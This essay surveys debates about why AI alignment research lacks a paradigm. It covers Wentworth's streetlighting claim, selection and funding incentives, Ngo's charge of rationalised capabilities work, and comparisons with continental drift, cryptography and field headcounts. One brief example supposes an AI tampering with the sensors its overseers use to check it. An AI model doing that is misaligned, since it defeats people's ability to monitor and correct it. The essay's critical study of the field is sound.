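When researchers can't tell which work is succeeding, other things influence what they work on, including what funders can see and what employers want. In December 2024 John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem, that such influences had steered the field in a bad direction. He had hoped alignment would find a paradigm and then progress much faster, but wrote that this hope was now "basically dead". He saw some signs of a paradigm forming, but thought most researchers were streetlighting. The word comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is.

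Wentworth took this claim as given. He thought that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, and he sent readers who disagreed to earlier posts by himself and Nate Soares. The postmortem explains why researchers might streetlight, but even a good explanation doesn't show that they do.

### Who stays in the field

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate. He gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob is producing something, but not whether it makes anyone safer.

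An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 100 people work on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and that nobody joins. Each year, 40 per cent of those working on hard problems give up and leave the field, as do 10 per cent of those working on easy ones. After five years, about 8 and 59 remain, so 88 per cent of the field works on easy problems, although nobody has decided that those problems matter more.

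Newcomers weaken the effect. If 50 people a year start on each kind of problem, the numbers settle when departures match arrivals, with 125 people on hard problems (40 per cent of 125 is 50) and 500 on easy ones, so 80 per cent work on easy problems. If the number of newcomers doubles every year, that share settles at only 56 per cent, because most people have arrived too recently to have given up. Even if everyone on a hard problem left within a year, the share would be only about 65 per cent.

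Interpretability grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, roughly doubling every year. If alignment as a whole grew at a similar rate, departures from hard problems could alone give easy problems a modest majority, but not the "large majority" that Wentworth describes. A large majority would also require more people to start on easy problems than on hard ones. Newcomers might start on easy problems because most mentors work on them, in which case a small early imbalance could keep growing.

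Some testimony supports Wentworth's account of how funding works. One researcher who gave up the "paper grind" said they would have done so sooner if they had not depended on short-term grants that required visible progress. Another person in the same discussion blamed funders and field-builders for what had gone wrong, and said this was partly why they had quit alignment. But Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 despite its own advisers' doubts, so at least one large funder has paid for work on hard problems without being able to see that it was succeeding.

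Wentworth points out that the easy problems might still be the right ones to work on under this model, since its arithmetic is the same whether the problem Alice abandoned was vital or hopeless.

### What companies select

Wentworth thinks AI companies also select among theories. He imagines a chief executive called Sam, who wants to be the first to build very capable AI but needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Paul's view, read loosely, sometimes permits racing. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through his company is more favourable to racing than Paul's own.

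If companies choose this way, a theory's popularity inside them is poor evidence that it is true. This holds even if everyone involved is honest, and Paul may still be right. A reviewer who disliked most of the postmortem agreed that AI companies give people incentives to think alignment is easy.

A commenter on Ngo's *What just happened?* recalls joining DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018. According to the comment, staff then guided researchers who were asked about existential risk to call such talk science-fiction alarmism and change the subject to health or climate. Relaxing this guidance took months of internal advocacy. The resistance came mostly from middle managers who did not know enough to see that very capable AI might arrive soon, rather than from senior leaders. Later, supporting safety work improved a person's standing in the company.

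That is one person's memory of public statements, and it doesn't show that DeepMind's researchers changed what they studied. Commercial pressure can also affect what other people can build on. Sam Marks of Anthropic wrote in the same thread that he now publishes less than he used to. Some of the work is routine or involves company secrets, and some makes models more valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues before releasing it.

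### Flinching away

Selection can't explain why newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone has rewarded them. Wentworth offers a psychological explanation through the example of a third researcher, Carol. While studying how to get a model to report what it knows, Carol realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, but she can't see where to start and goes back to something easier.

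On this account, Carol finds reasons for her work after choosing it. She may add an assumption that makes the problem simpler and insist that the problem would otherwise be impossible. She may say that partial progress is still useful, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't consider whether her work helps to align a superintelligent system, because the people around her treat that work as useful.

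The closest he comes to citing an experiment is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. He had heard that the exercise reliably led players to make convenient assumptions. This makes it plausible that researchers do the same, but unlike alignment researchers, the players knew that a solution existed.

One commenter asked whether the flinch really happens, since alignment researchers gain respect by pointing out new difficulties. A second was sure it did, and recalled people openly saying that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat. They also disagreed about how common streetlighting is. The second commenter suggested that over 90 per cent of the money for this work went to people who did not seriously claim that their work would plausibly solve the main problem. The first thought about 90 per cent of the alignment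 researchers they knew were doing work that looked good by that standard. Neither had counted, and they may have been thinking of different people.

A more basic weakness of the flinching model is that any defence a researcher offers can count as further evidence of flinching, since Wentworth says that someone argued out of one rationalisation will quickly find another. One of Carol's excuses, that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problems, is close to the plan that Marks defends publicly and at length. Anyone who dismisses it as a rationalisation still has to show that the plan is bad. Another reviewer called explanations like the flinching model "armchair psychologizing" and their least favourite kind of forum post.

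### Who joins

Wentworth puts most of the blame on recruitment. He believes the main route into alignment in recent years has been university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. According to him, these clubs attract fairly ordinary science and engineering students, who lack the skill to see how to approach the hardest problems. He would rather recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc. He has only an undergraduate degree himself, and says the ability is what matters, but he has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study. He also wants the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they reward one another for progress on hard problems.

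MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, is the first programme Wentworth mentions as a destination for such students. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, postdocs made up about 10 per cent of its scholars, and the programme wanted more of them. This figure is old and covers only one programme. It fits Wentworth's claim that most entrants are below the level he wants, but it doesn't show how many of the other scholars were doctoral students and how many had come straight from a first degree. One reviewer wrote, without giving numbers, that Wentworth was simply wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS scholars.

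Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-director, described the ideal applicant as having technical research experience, preferably at postgraduate level. That is well above the standard Wentworth attributes to the field, though it describes an ideal applicant rather than a typical one. Kidd has also written that he doesn't believe a doctorate is necessary for AI safety research. He has the qualification Wentworth wants, a doctorate in physics, but while at the University of Queensland, where he earned it, he also spent four years organising an effective altruism group, the recruiting route Wentworth distrusts.

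A reply to *The Field of AI Alignment* questions whether the work requires a physicist's ability. It argues that the hard parts of alignment take an unusual set of skills more than raw technical power. In a field without a paradigm, researchers have to judge for themselves what makes sense, notice when they are confused, invent new concepts, and believe that they might find something everyone else has missed. If this is right, recruiting many physicists could produce a more mathematical kind of streetlighting, in which researchers work on problems because they are tractable.

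Theorists can also drive people out. A researcher MIRI once supported praised its contributions to the field but thought it had become something of an echo chamber and had engaged too little with earlier research. MIRI's extreme pessimism also sapped people's motivation. If MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so people might as well assume it was wrong. That could have pushed people away from hard problems even if funders had been patient.

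### Whether easy problems are the right ones

The most common reply to Wentworth is that choosing a tractable problem is often correct. For example, a researcher might have a 1 per cent chance of solving a hard problem worth 100 units, and a 50 per cent chance of solving an easy one worth 5. The expected values are 1 and 2.5, so the researcher should take the easy problem.

But this assumes that the easy result has value on its own. Suppose it is worthless unless somebody also solves the hard problem, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will. Its expected value drops to 0.25, and the hard problem becomes the better choice. Wentworth believes alignment is like this, and that a few hard problems are bottlenecks for everything else. His critics think partial progress reduces risk by itself or helps other people make further progress. They disagree about the structure of the alignment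 problem, which we can't learn from Alice's and Bob's careers.

Raemon, a commenter under Ngo's essay, made a version of the bottleneck argument that doesn't depend on easy work being worthless. In this version, companies will eventually fix any problem that is obvious to them and costs them money. If safety researchers fix such a problem early, the company moves on faster, and nobody gains much time. If they work on obscure problems instead, they might at least have ruled out some dead ends by the time an accident makes everyone pay attention. Someone replied that governments need to understand a problem much better before they agree to stop and wait for a solution than a company does before it starts fixing it, so making a known problem more obvious could still be valuable. The same person accepted a weaker form of Raemon's argument, that work on obvious problems makes less difference than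 it seems to.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, replied to Wentworth that most work in many fields is bad, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, though a few people do good work anyway. He said alignment would have to be exceptionally healthy to avoid this. That makes it less surprising that much alignment research is weak, but it is less comforting if time is short. One of Wentworth's defenders said the field as it was in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by streetlighting, but only after a very long time.

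Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objected on behalf of the theorists Wentworth was trying to help. He had helped organise ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory that Wentworth held up as a model, and he shared some of Wentworth's worries. But he thought a blanket dismissal of other people's work was unfair and uninformed, and would make it harder to win support for theory. He also thought any successful theory would have to engage with ordinary machine learning. He defended research on debate, demonstrations of alarming behaviour and sparse autoencoders. His defence of sparse autoencoders now looks weak, since Google DeepMind's researchers gave them a lower priority a few months later.

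People who replied to him asked what theorists should do instead. If someone believes that almost all current work misses the main problem, staying politely silent lets the majority view prevail. One reply accepted that experimental research was valuable, but argued that another researcher would add more to theory because it was much more neglected. Gietelink Oldenziel also considers theory neglected, and he and Wentworth disagree more about how to attract people to it than about whether it needs them. The risk of Wentworth's plan for a separate community is that its members would mostly talk to each other and face little pressure to solve problems that their rivals recognise.

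### Arguments that suit an employer

Wentworth describes people who avoid a hard problem. Ngo went further in 2026 and accused alignment researchers of finding safety reasons for work that made AI more capable. His history in *What just happened?* includes RLHF and the direct ancestor of ChatGPT. He argues that researchers who justify a project by its marginal effect on the future can nearly always find some possible future in which it helps, and that money, prestige and the wish to matter then determine which possibility they take seriously.

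Ngo's main example is the argument from "overhang". An overhang is an unused supply of something AI needs, such as computer chips, which could allow a sudden jump in ability once people learn to use it. Some researchers argued that early progress was safer because it would use up the supply and make later progress gradual. He observes that people applied this argument to better algorithms, larger investments and public awareness of what AI could do, each time assuming that some other shortage would keep progress slow. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limiting factor was always whatever no safety researcher had yet decided to speed up. He remembers Sam Altman arguing that faster progress would help with an overhang of chips, and was shocked to learn later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

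A commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. According to the commenter, its proponents accepted that early work would bring very capable AI sooner, but they expected progress to be slower at the dangerous stage because fewer chips would exist by then. They also thought a month of safety research at that stage was worth more than a month now. The commenter admitted that impressive products also attract investment in chips, which could cancel the benefit, and ChatGPT did attract many billions of dollars. The argument may have been wrong, but it was coherent, and someone could have made it honestly.

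Ngo also thinks the community counted too many indirect contributions as alignment research. Christiano developed RLHF partly as a step towards better ways of supervising AI, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, justified building larger models partly on the grounds that research like Christiano's needed them. Each step away from the original problem makes the benefit to alignment harder to check, while the gain in capability is immediate. Ngo compares such justifications to an investor's promise to ride a bubble and sell just before it bursts.

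He includes himself in the criticism. He says prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once downvoted one of the few early forum posts to discuss criticising AI companies because he was afraid the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This makes his account more credible as a description of how it felt to be there, but we can't tell from it how many other people had the same motives.

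Ngo bases his case on motives because he doesn't think anyone can reliably calculate whether speeding up AI did more harm than good. A commenter named Lukas objected that the people Ngo criticises agreed that speeding up AI was bad in itself, but thought other benefits outweighed it. To show that they reasoned badly by their own standards, Ngo would have to estimate the harms and benefits after all, or find arguments so weak or inconsistent that only self-deception could explain them. Ngo took the second course. He pointed out that Christiano had not discussed InstructGPT's results when he later assessed the effects of RLHF, and that researchers at DeepMind had called language models safer than systems trained by trial and error, but then trained their language models the same way. He proposed that people should by default treat an appeal to unverifiable alternatives as a rationalisation,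 unless the person making it had shown a lot of integrity. Lukas thought a community should let people reason about such alternatives, and accept some rationalisation, rather than forbid such reasoning.

Some evidence supports Ngo. A former OpenAI researcher wrote in the thread that they had argued with everyone involved over the claim that WebGPT would make models more honest, which they considered an obviously poor reason for the work. So at least one colleague saw the weakness of the argument at the time.

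Other evidence counts against Ngo's explanation. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation that does alignment theory, which one wouldn't expect of people motivated mainly by influence. Ngo answered that people join prestigious companies, do what their colleagues approve of, and get less out of staying after a few years. That may be so, but an explanation that fits both staying and leaving doesn't gain much support from either. Marks also fits the explanation poorly. He works at Anthropic, yet he advised readers that speeding up a favoured AI company was very unlikely to be their best way of improving the world, and warned them that company recruiters might mislead them.

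Ngo also had to withdraw his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. One reader pointed out that publication had been delayed by about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing the paper at all. Ngo explained that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's position as senior author. The mistake shows how unreliable it is to infer people's motives from their work.

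Several readers offered simpler explanations. One thought that people with very different assumptions about AI would disagree about strategy in this way even if none of them were especially biased. Ngo calls producing the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization", a term he applied to activist movements before he applied it to alignment. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to that earlier use, argues that ordinary mistakes explain most such cases and are more useful to study directly. Someone also told Ngo that his own contrarian essays had won him status and approval, so he too might be following his incentives.

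### Credit for steps not taken

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, largely accepted Ngo's ideals but thought he had underestimated how much people sacrifice by living by them. At a retreat in early 2023, Kulveit's group discussed how language models were limited by having no space to write out their reasoning, and how to make them better at acting on their own. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and went back to studying agents made up of other agents. Kulveit believes that if they had pursued the ideas, they might have become richer and better known. Instead, they had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

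Ngo wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He praises Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about the dangers of AI, but argues that people listened partly because Kokotajlo had worked there. In his view, a more far-sighted Kokotajlo who refused to join OpenAI would have had trouble getting noticed.

This selection effect doesn't depend on anyone flinching or lying. It also makes the published record misleading, because people can't examine the ideas researchers decided against. One reader suggested that researchers could post a cryptographic hash of each dangerous idea and reveal the idea after someone else publishes it. Another reader, who had already considered this, replied that proving you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which few people would do for something they meant to abandon. Rewarding restraint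 directly is also difficult, since anyone can claim to have held back.

Ngo answered that communities which do give credit for restraint will be more effective in the long run, even if they stay small. Oliver Habryka said that such a community already exists around him, and that he is much more likely to invite Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, to private events he organises than someone who used to work at an AI company. But the commenter he was answering had searched YouTube for both Garrabrant and Ngo, and found a couple of talks by Garrabrant and many appearances by Ngo.

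Kulveit doubts that most people can keep turning down money and status. In his experience, they gradually come to believe that the rewarding choice is harmless or even helpful, and seldom decide to do harm for pay. Intelligence only helps them find cleverer justifications. He would rather change the incentives than rely on people to make sacrifices. His own group's funding has improved since the start of 2026, and it is now growing fairly fast, so the incentives against such work are not fixed.

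### What would tell selection from good judgment

All these accounts predict a field full of people working on tractable problems with visible results, but so does the view that researchers have chosen sensibly. Distinguishing that view from the others requires evidence from cases where they predict different behaviour.

To test why people leave a problem, someone could follow several years of trainees, record the problem each started on, and ask those who switched why they did and whether they would have stayed with five years of secure funding. If Wentworth is right, many would say they would have stayed. If people are setting priorities well, most should say they learned something that made the problem look less promising. People may misremember their reasons, so it would be better to ask them at the start what would make them switch.

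A funder could test this more directly by randomly assigning qualified applicants either a one-year grant or a five-year grant with no demand for early results. If many more people with long grants stayed on hard problems, that would show that short grants push people away from them. To find out whether they were right to stay, the funder would also need reviewers from rival schools to judge after five years whether the extra time had produced anything they wanted to use.

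Testing Ngo's charge requires written records. He suggests that people state publicly which beliefs their plans depend on, and admit when one turns out to be false. For example, someone who takes a job at an AI company because its models are too weak to be dangerous should reconsider when the models become stronger. If researchers' reasons keep changing while their jobs stay the same, rationalisation becomes the better explanation. Ngo can cite a few such cases, but he chose them because they fit his argument.

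Automation may provide another, unplanned test of why researchers choose the problems they do. Anthropic's agents can already reduce alignment failures that have good benchmarks. As this work takes less human effort, researchers who chose it for its tractability should start moving to problems that agents can't yet score, while those who chose it because it reliably produces papers will have less reason to move, since the agents will help them produce more.

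## Whether a single paradigm should be expected by now

Ten years may be an ordinary time for a field to go without a paradigm, and alignment may not be the kind of field that settles on a single one. People who blame selection, incentives or weak feedback for the lack of a paradigm assume, perhaps wrongly, that alignment should have found one by now.

### Fifty-five years of continental drift

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Others had noticed that the coasts of Africa and South America roughly match, but Wegener had better evidence. Geologists had found fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile, only in southern Africa and South America. Ancient ice sheets had left similar deposits in India, Australia, southern Africa and South America, a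 pattern that made more sense if these lands had once lain together near the South Pole.

Most geologists thought animals had crossed the oceans on land bridges that later sank. Wegener objected that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge could not sink into it. But he could not explain what moved the continents. He suggested the tides and a force from the earth's rotation, and the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that neither was nearly strong enough. Wegener also relied on some poor longitude measurements, from which he concluded that Greenland was moving west by many metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres.

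When Wegener died in 1930, few geologists in Europe or North America accepted his theory. In Britain, Arthur Holmes had proposed that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents, but nobody could test this. The theory had more support in South Africa, where Alexander du Toit kept collecting evidence for it.

New kinds of measurement revived the question in the 1950s. Some rocks preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field from when they formed. British researchers used them to trace where the north magnetic pole seemed to have been over hundreds of millions of years. The paths traced from European and North American rocks differed, but they largely coincided if the Atlantic had once been closed.

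In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. A year later Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge described how to check this. The earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses, so if molten rock cools at a ridge and then moves away from it, the sea floor should have matching magnetic stripes on both sides. Lawrence Morley had the same idea in Canada, but two journals rejected his paper.

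The distance from the ridge to the edge of a stripe should be

d = vt

where v is the speed at which the floor moves away from the ridge and t is the time since the reversal. By modern dating, one reversal happened 0.78 million years ago and another 2.58 million. If the floor moves 4.5 centimetres a year, the edges lie 35 and 116 kilometres from the ridge. At a slower ridge both distances shrink, but the second is always 3.3 times the first. One set of dates, which geologists had worked out from lava on land, therefore had to fit every ridge in the world.

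Few people were convinced at first, because the surveys were untidy and the dates were still uncertain. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published measurements from a ship that had crossed a ridge in the South Pacific. The measurements from the two sides of the ridge were almost mirror images, and they fitted the dates. In 1967 Lynn Sykes used earthquake records to confirm a surprising prediction by the geophysicist Tuzo Wilson about which way the rock slips along faults between sections of ridge. Within about two years most earth scientists in the West had accepted that the earth's surface consists of moving plates, though Jeffreys never did.

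Geologists accepted continental drift about 55 years after Wegener's lecture but only about five years after Vine and Matthews's paper. Better arguments could not have sped this up much, because geologists needed magnetometers that a ship could tow, which were developed from wartime submarine detectors.

One possible defense of alignment researchers is that they also lacked anything suitable to measure until capable language models arrived around 2020, so they have had only six years. But geologists could always study the earth itself, while the systems that worry alignment researchers most don't exist yet, so Wegener's position may be a better comparison than Vine's.

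### Cryptography after 1976

Cryptography changed much faster. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work in secret, and two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a key securely. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

Suppose Ann and Ben openly agree to take powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. Ann secretly picks 3 and announces 2³ = 8. Ben secretly picks 4 and announces 5, the remainder of 2⁴ = 16. Ann raises Ben's number to her secret power and gets 5³ = 125, which leaves 4. Ben does the same with Ann's number and gets 8⁴ = 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share the number 4, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper would have to work out one of the secret powers. That is easy with 11, but nobody knows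 a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer when the divisor is a suitable prime hundreds of digits long.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the first widely used public-key encryption system in 1977. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of secure encryption, roughly that an eavesdropper with limited computing power should learn nothing useful from the coded message. They also proved that anyone who could break their system could solve a problem in number theory that mathematicians believed to be hard. Other researchers copied this approach, defining the attacker exactly and proving that a successful attack would solve such a problem. By the mid-1980s academic cryptography had an exemplar, a regular conference and plenty of puzzles.

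Public-key cryptography had advantages that alignment lacks. Researchers could safely attack one another's systems, and a successful attack proved that a system was insecure. Hellman and Ralph Merkle published one system in 1978, and Shamir broke it in 1982. There were also few established academics to convince. Starting the count in 1976 makes progress look faster than it was, because three people at the British intelligence agency GCHQ had found the main ideas between 1970 and 1974 but could not publish them.

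Cryptography's definitions of security also left out some attacks. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by timing a computer's calculations, but the proofs had covered only attackers who saw the messages. A paradigm for alignment might similarly give researchers equally good proofs about a simplified model that omits an important way real systems can fail.

### What famous successes leave out

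Geology and cryptography are convenient examples because both have already found a paradigm. Averaging the time that famous fields took to find one gives too short an estimate, because it excludes fields that still lack one.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 100 fields begin together and that each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a paradigm in any decade. After fifty years, about 41 have found one. If we count each success at the end of its decade, those 41 took 28 years on average. If we could wait until all 100 had found one, the average would be 100 years. To estimate the average for real fields, a historian would have to list young fields without knowing how they turned out, and include the ones that failed.

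The same bias affects stories about neglected ideas. Samuel Warren Carey, an Australian geologist, correctly defended continental drift when it was unpopular. He then argued for decades that the continents had separated because the earth was expanding. Hardly anyone now remembers that theory, although it also explained why the continents' coastlines match.

Nobody knows how likely a young field is to find a paradigm in a given year. But even if the chance were 10 per cent every year, about a third of fields would still lack one after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Ten years without a paradigm is therefore weak evidence that alignment researchers have done something wrong, and equally weak evidence that they are about to succeed.

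### How many people have worked on it

Another possible excuse is that hardly anyone has tried. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated the number of full-time workers at each organisation he could find. His estimates add up to 604 people doing technical AI safety research at 67 active organisations, and about 500 more working on governance, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The curve he fitted to the technical numbers since 2010 grows by 21 per cent a year, doubling roughly every three and a half years.

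Both ends of this curve are doubtful. McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its current size, so he estimated about 50 researchers in 2015. A reader who remembered that year guessed there had been at most 30, and McAleese agreed his estimate was too high. Growth from 30 to 604 in ten years would be about 35 per cent a year.

The figure for 2025 is probably too low. Another reader noticed that McAleese kept raising his numbers for past years, and calculated that he might be undercounting by 50 to 100 per cent, which would make the true figure about 900 to 1,200. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing.

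The answer also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. McAleese's total for technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is 85. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (March 2026) reports 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, which together employ more than 11,000 people. The data firm Glass.ai produced that count from staff profiles, company websites and news articles, and included temporary fellows and people who report security bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called the 373 figure too low but declined to give their own.

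Fewer people work directly on alignment. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett's *PSA* (June 2026) lists only the Alignment Research Center, probably Sequent, a few researchers on agent foundations and debate at Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. Paul Christiano replied with an estimate of a few hundred people.

Growth of 21 per cent a year would also strengthen the selection effect that John Wentworth describes. In the earlier invented example, 56 per cent of the field ends up working on easy problems if intake doubles each year, compared with about 66 per cent if intake grows by 21 per cent a year.

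The headcount also gives a rough total for all the work so far. If a field has N workers this year and has always grown by a factor of g each year, its total in person-years is

T = N + N/g + N/g² + … = N / (1 − 1/g)

If AI safety had 604 technical researchers in 2025 and had grown by 21% a year, they had done about 3,500 person-years of research in total by then. More than half of that was in the last four years, so the field is younger, measured by research done, than its dates suggest.

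*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a forum post from March 2026, uses a wider definition and compares AI safety with other large efforts. The writer got the figures from Claude and ChatGPT, whose estimates for AI safety differed for reasons the writer could not find. The range for AI safety runs from the lowest estimate to the highest.

| Effort | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| AI safety since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |
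| Steam engine safety, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| American rocketry and its forerunners, to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
| The P versus NP problem since 1971 | 3,000–6,000, still unsolved |

The geometric mean of the AI safety range is about 10,000. Steam engine safety had received that much work by the 1880s, when engineers understood most of thermodynamics and were nearly finished. Rocketry had received it by 1950, when Wernher von Braun's team had fired most of the German rockets America had captured in the war and was starting to design a better one. The writer thinks alignment is somewhere between these two cases and guesses that it is 10 to 20 per cent done. The inputs are so rough that the comparison can rule out very little.

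A field can have a paradigm long before it solves its central problem. The P versus NP problem is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. By these estimates, mathematicians have spent about as much effort on it as AI safety researchers have on their problem, and have mainly learned which methods cannot work. They still share a paradigm, because they agree on what a proof would be and on which three approaches have failed.

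A discussion under McAleese's count compares the sizes of other projects, again using figures from ChatGPT. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers and Apollo about 400,000 workers, while Newton found the law of gravitation alone, though he built on Kepler's and Galileo's results. The larger projects could divide up the work because people already understood genes and rockets well enough when they began. A shortage of people can easily explain why alignment has many unsolved puzzles, but it explains the lack of a first paradigm less well, especially if Nate Soares is right that adding researchers barely speeds up the hardest parts.

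### Why a bigger field may not move faster

Growth might even slow a field down. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied about 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, researchers increasingly cite papers that are already famous.

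In electrical engineering, for example, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year. The share was 11.9 per cent at 50,000 papers a year and 16.7 per cent at 100,000. In large fields the list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year, and a new paper is less likely to ever join it.

Chu and Evans think this happens because nobody can read so many papers. Researchers and reviewers short of time judge a new paper by how it relates to work they already know. With so many new ideas competing for attention, none gradually builds up a following.

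They also found that the share of papers with a disruption score above zero fell from 49 per cent when a field published 1,000 papers a year to 13 per cent when it published 100,000. This result needs more caution than the others because fields were generally smaller in earlier decades, and older database records are more likely to lack references. Holst and colleagues blamed missing references for much of the apparent decline in disruption. Citation shares don't depend on the disruption index, but they are ambiguous too, since we would also expect a field doing normal science to have a stable list of famous papers.

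Alignment has perhaps a thousand researchers, which makes it far smaller than the fields where Chu and Evans saw the worst effects. Machine learning is much closer to that size. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* (2026) reports that the number of people with papers at NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, about 39 per cent a year. Experimental alignment researchers use machine learning's methods and often publish at its conferences. They may therefore be short of people, as small fields are, while also facing the fixed list of famous papers found in large ones. If so, a new idea about alignment might spread more easily outside the main machine learning conferences, as many did on forums before 2015.

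Oliver Habryka made a similar argument in a 2022 debate with people who wanted to recruit thousands of researchers. He expected large groups to become conformist, partly because any member can damage the reputation of all the others. Leading researchers had told him that their environment had become worse for thinking as newcomers arrived. One of his opponents replied that more people would try more agendas, making it more likely that one of the agendas was right. Neither had data on alignment, and both effects could be real.

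The number of newcomers has grown since then. One review of training programmes projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, while organisations struggled to find experienced researchers to supervise them. Kuhn thought that students learn a paradigm from solved problems. If he was right, a field with several times more trainees than teachers may have trouble passing on any paradigm.

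### Several paradigms for one aim

In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, argued that alignment should not look for a single paradigm, though he acknowledged that paradigms are useful. Complexity theorists can place a new paper without knowing who wrote it, because there are only a few types of result and everyone knows how each type fits into the whole. He wrote that alignment researchers usually have to guess a post's purpose from its author's name.

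Shimi reduced alignment to the phrase "Make AIs well-behaved" and divided research according to its parts. Some researchers study what sort of AI people will build, which resembles natural science because it concerns something happening in the world. Others study what "well-behaved" should mean, which he compared to the way computer scientists made the idea of computation exact. A third group looks for solutions and must assume answers to the other two questions. Each kind of work could have one or more paradigms of its own.

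He saw two ways to force everything into one paradigm and disliked both. Researchers could all study one basic idea, such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious. But a field's first paradigm seldom suits the questions that later turn out to matter, and replacing it can take decades or centuries. With AI advancing quickly, he thought it unwise to rely on one such idea. Alternatively, researchers could settle on assumptions about what AIs will be like and what good behaviour is, then work on solving the problem under those assumptions. That would make progress easy to measure, but the assumptions might be wrong.

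Shimi's division helps with some of the disputes in this field. Much of the disagreement between MIRI's researchers and the inventors of RLHF is about what kind of AI to assume, which is the first part of his phrase, though it is often taken to be about solutions. The shutdown problem assumes a machine whose designers wrote its utility function, while RLHF assumes a trained network. The division helps less with the dispute between Christiano and his critics, which is mainly about how present systems will change as they improve.

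A commenter objected that Shimi's structure was itself an attempt to give alignment a paradigm, because it set out which kinds of work exist and how they fit together. The commenter saw being paradigmatic as a matter of degree. Shimi largely agreed, and said he had meant his last rewrite to suggest that this was the right way to make the field paradigmatic. Other readers doubted that anyone held the view he was attacking, and he conceded that he had heard it only in private conversations.

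The objection is right if "paradigm" has Kuhn's wide sense of everything a community shares. But Shimi's structure contains no exemplar. Researchers can use it to see where a result belongs but not how to get one, so nobody could learn to do alignment research from it the way physics students learn from the pendulum.

Medicine supports Shimi's main point. Doctors share an aim, but surgeons, immunologists and epidemiologists learn from different solved problems, and few people think medicine has failed because it lacks a single paradigm. Alignment is also defined by its aim, so if it develops the same way, some of its branches should have paradigms, as interpretability did in 2024, while the field as a whole has none. The comparison is limited, because doctors can check whether a patient recovers even when specialists disagree about why.

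### A field that can change its mind

A member of the LessWrong team took a different view in a conversation published on the site. They had once wanted alignment to become paradigmatic, because researchers seem to get so much done in that phase. They later came to think that finding the right paradigm was at least as much of the work as research within one, and that the field should try to become able to create a paradigm, notice when it fails, and create another.

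The other participant asked whether this would happen anyway, since people find the faults in a first paradigm by using it. The reply was that people may resist leaving a paradigm they are used to, and that alignment doesn't have years to lose that way. The other participant also doubted that anyone could steer a field from above, because paradigms come from individual researchers' choices and from whatever spreads socially.

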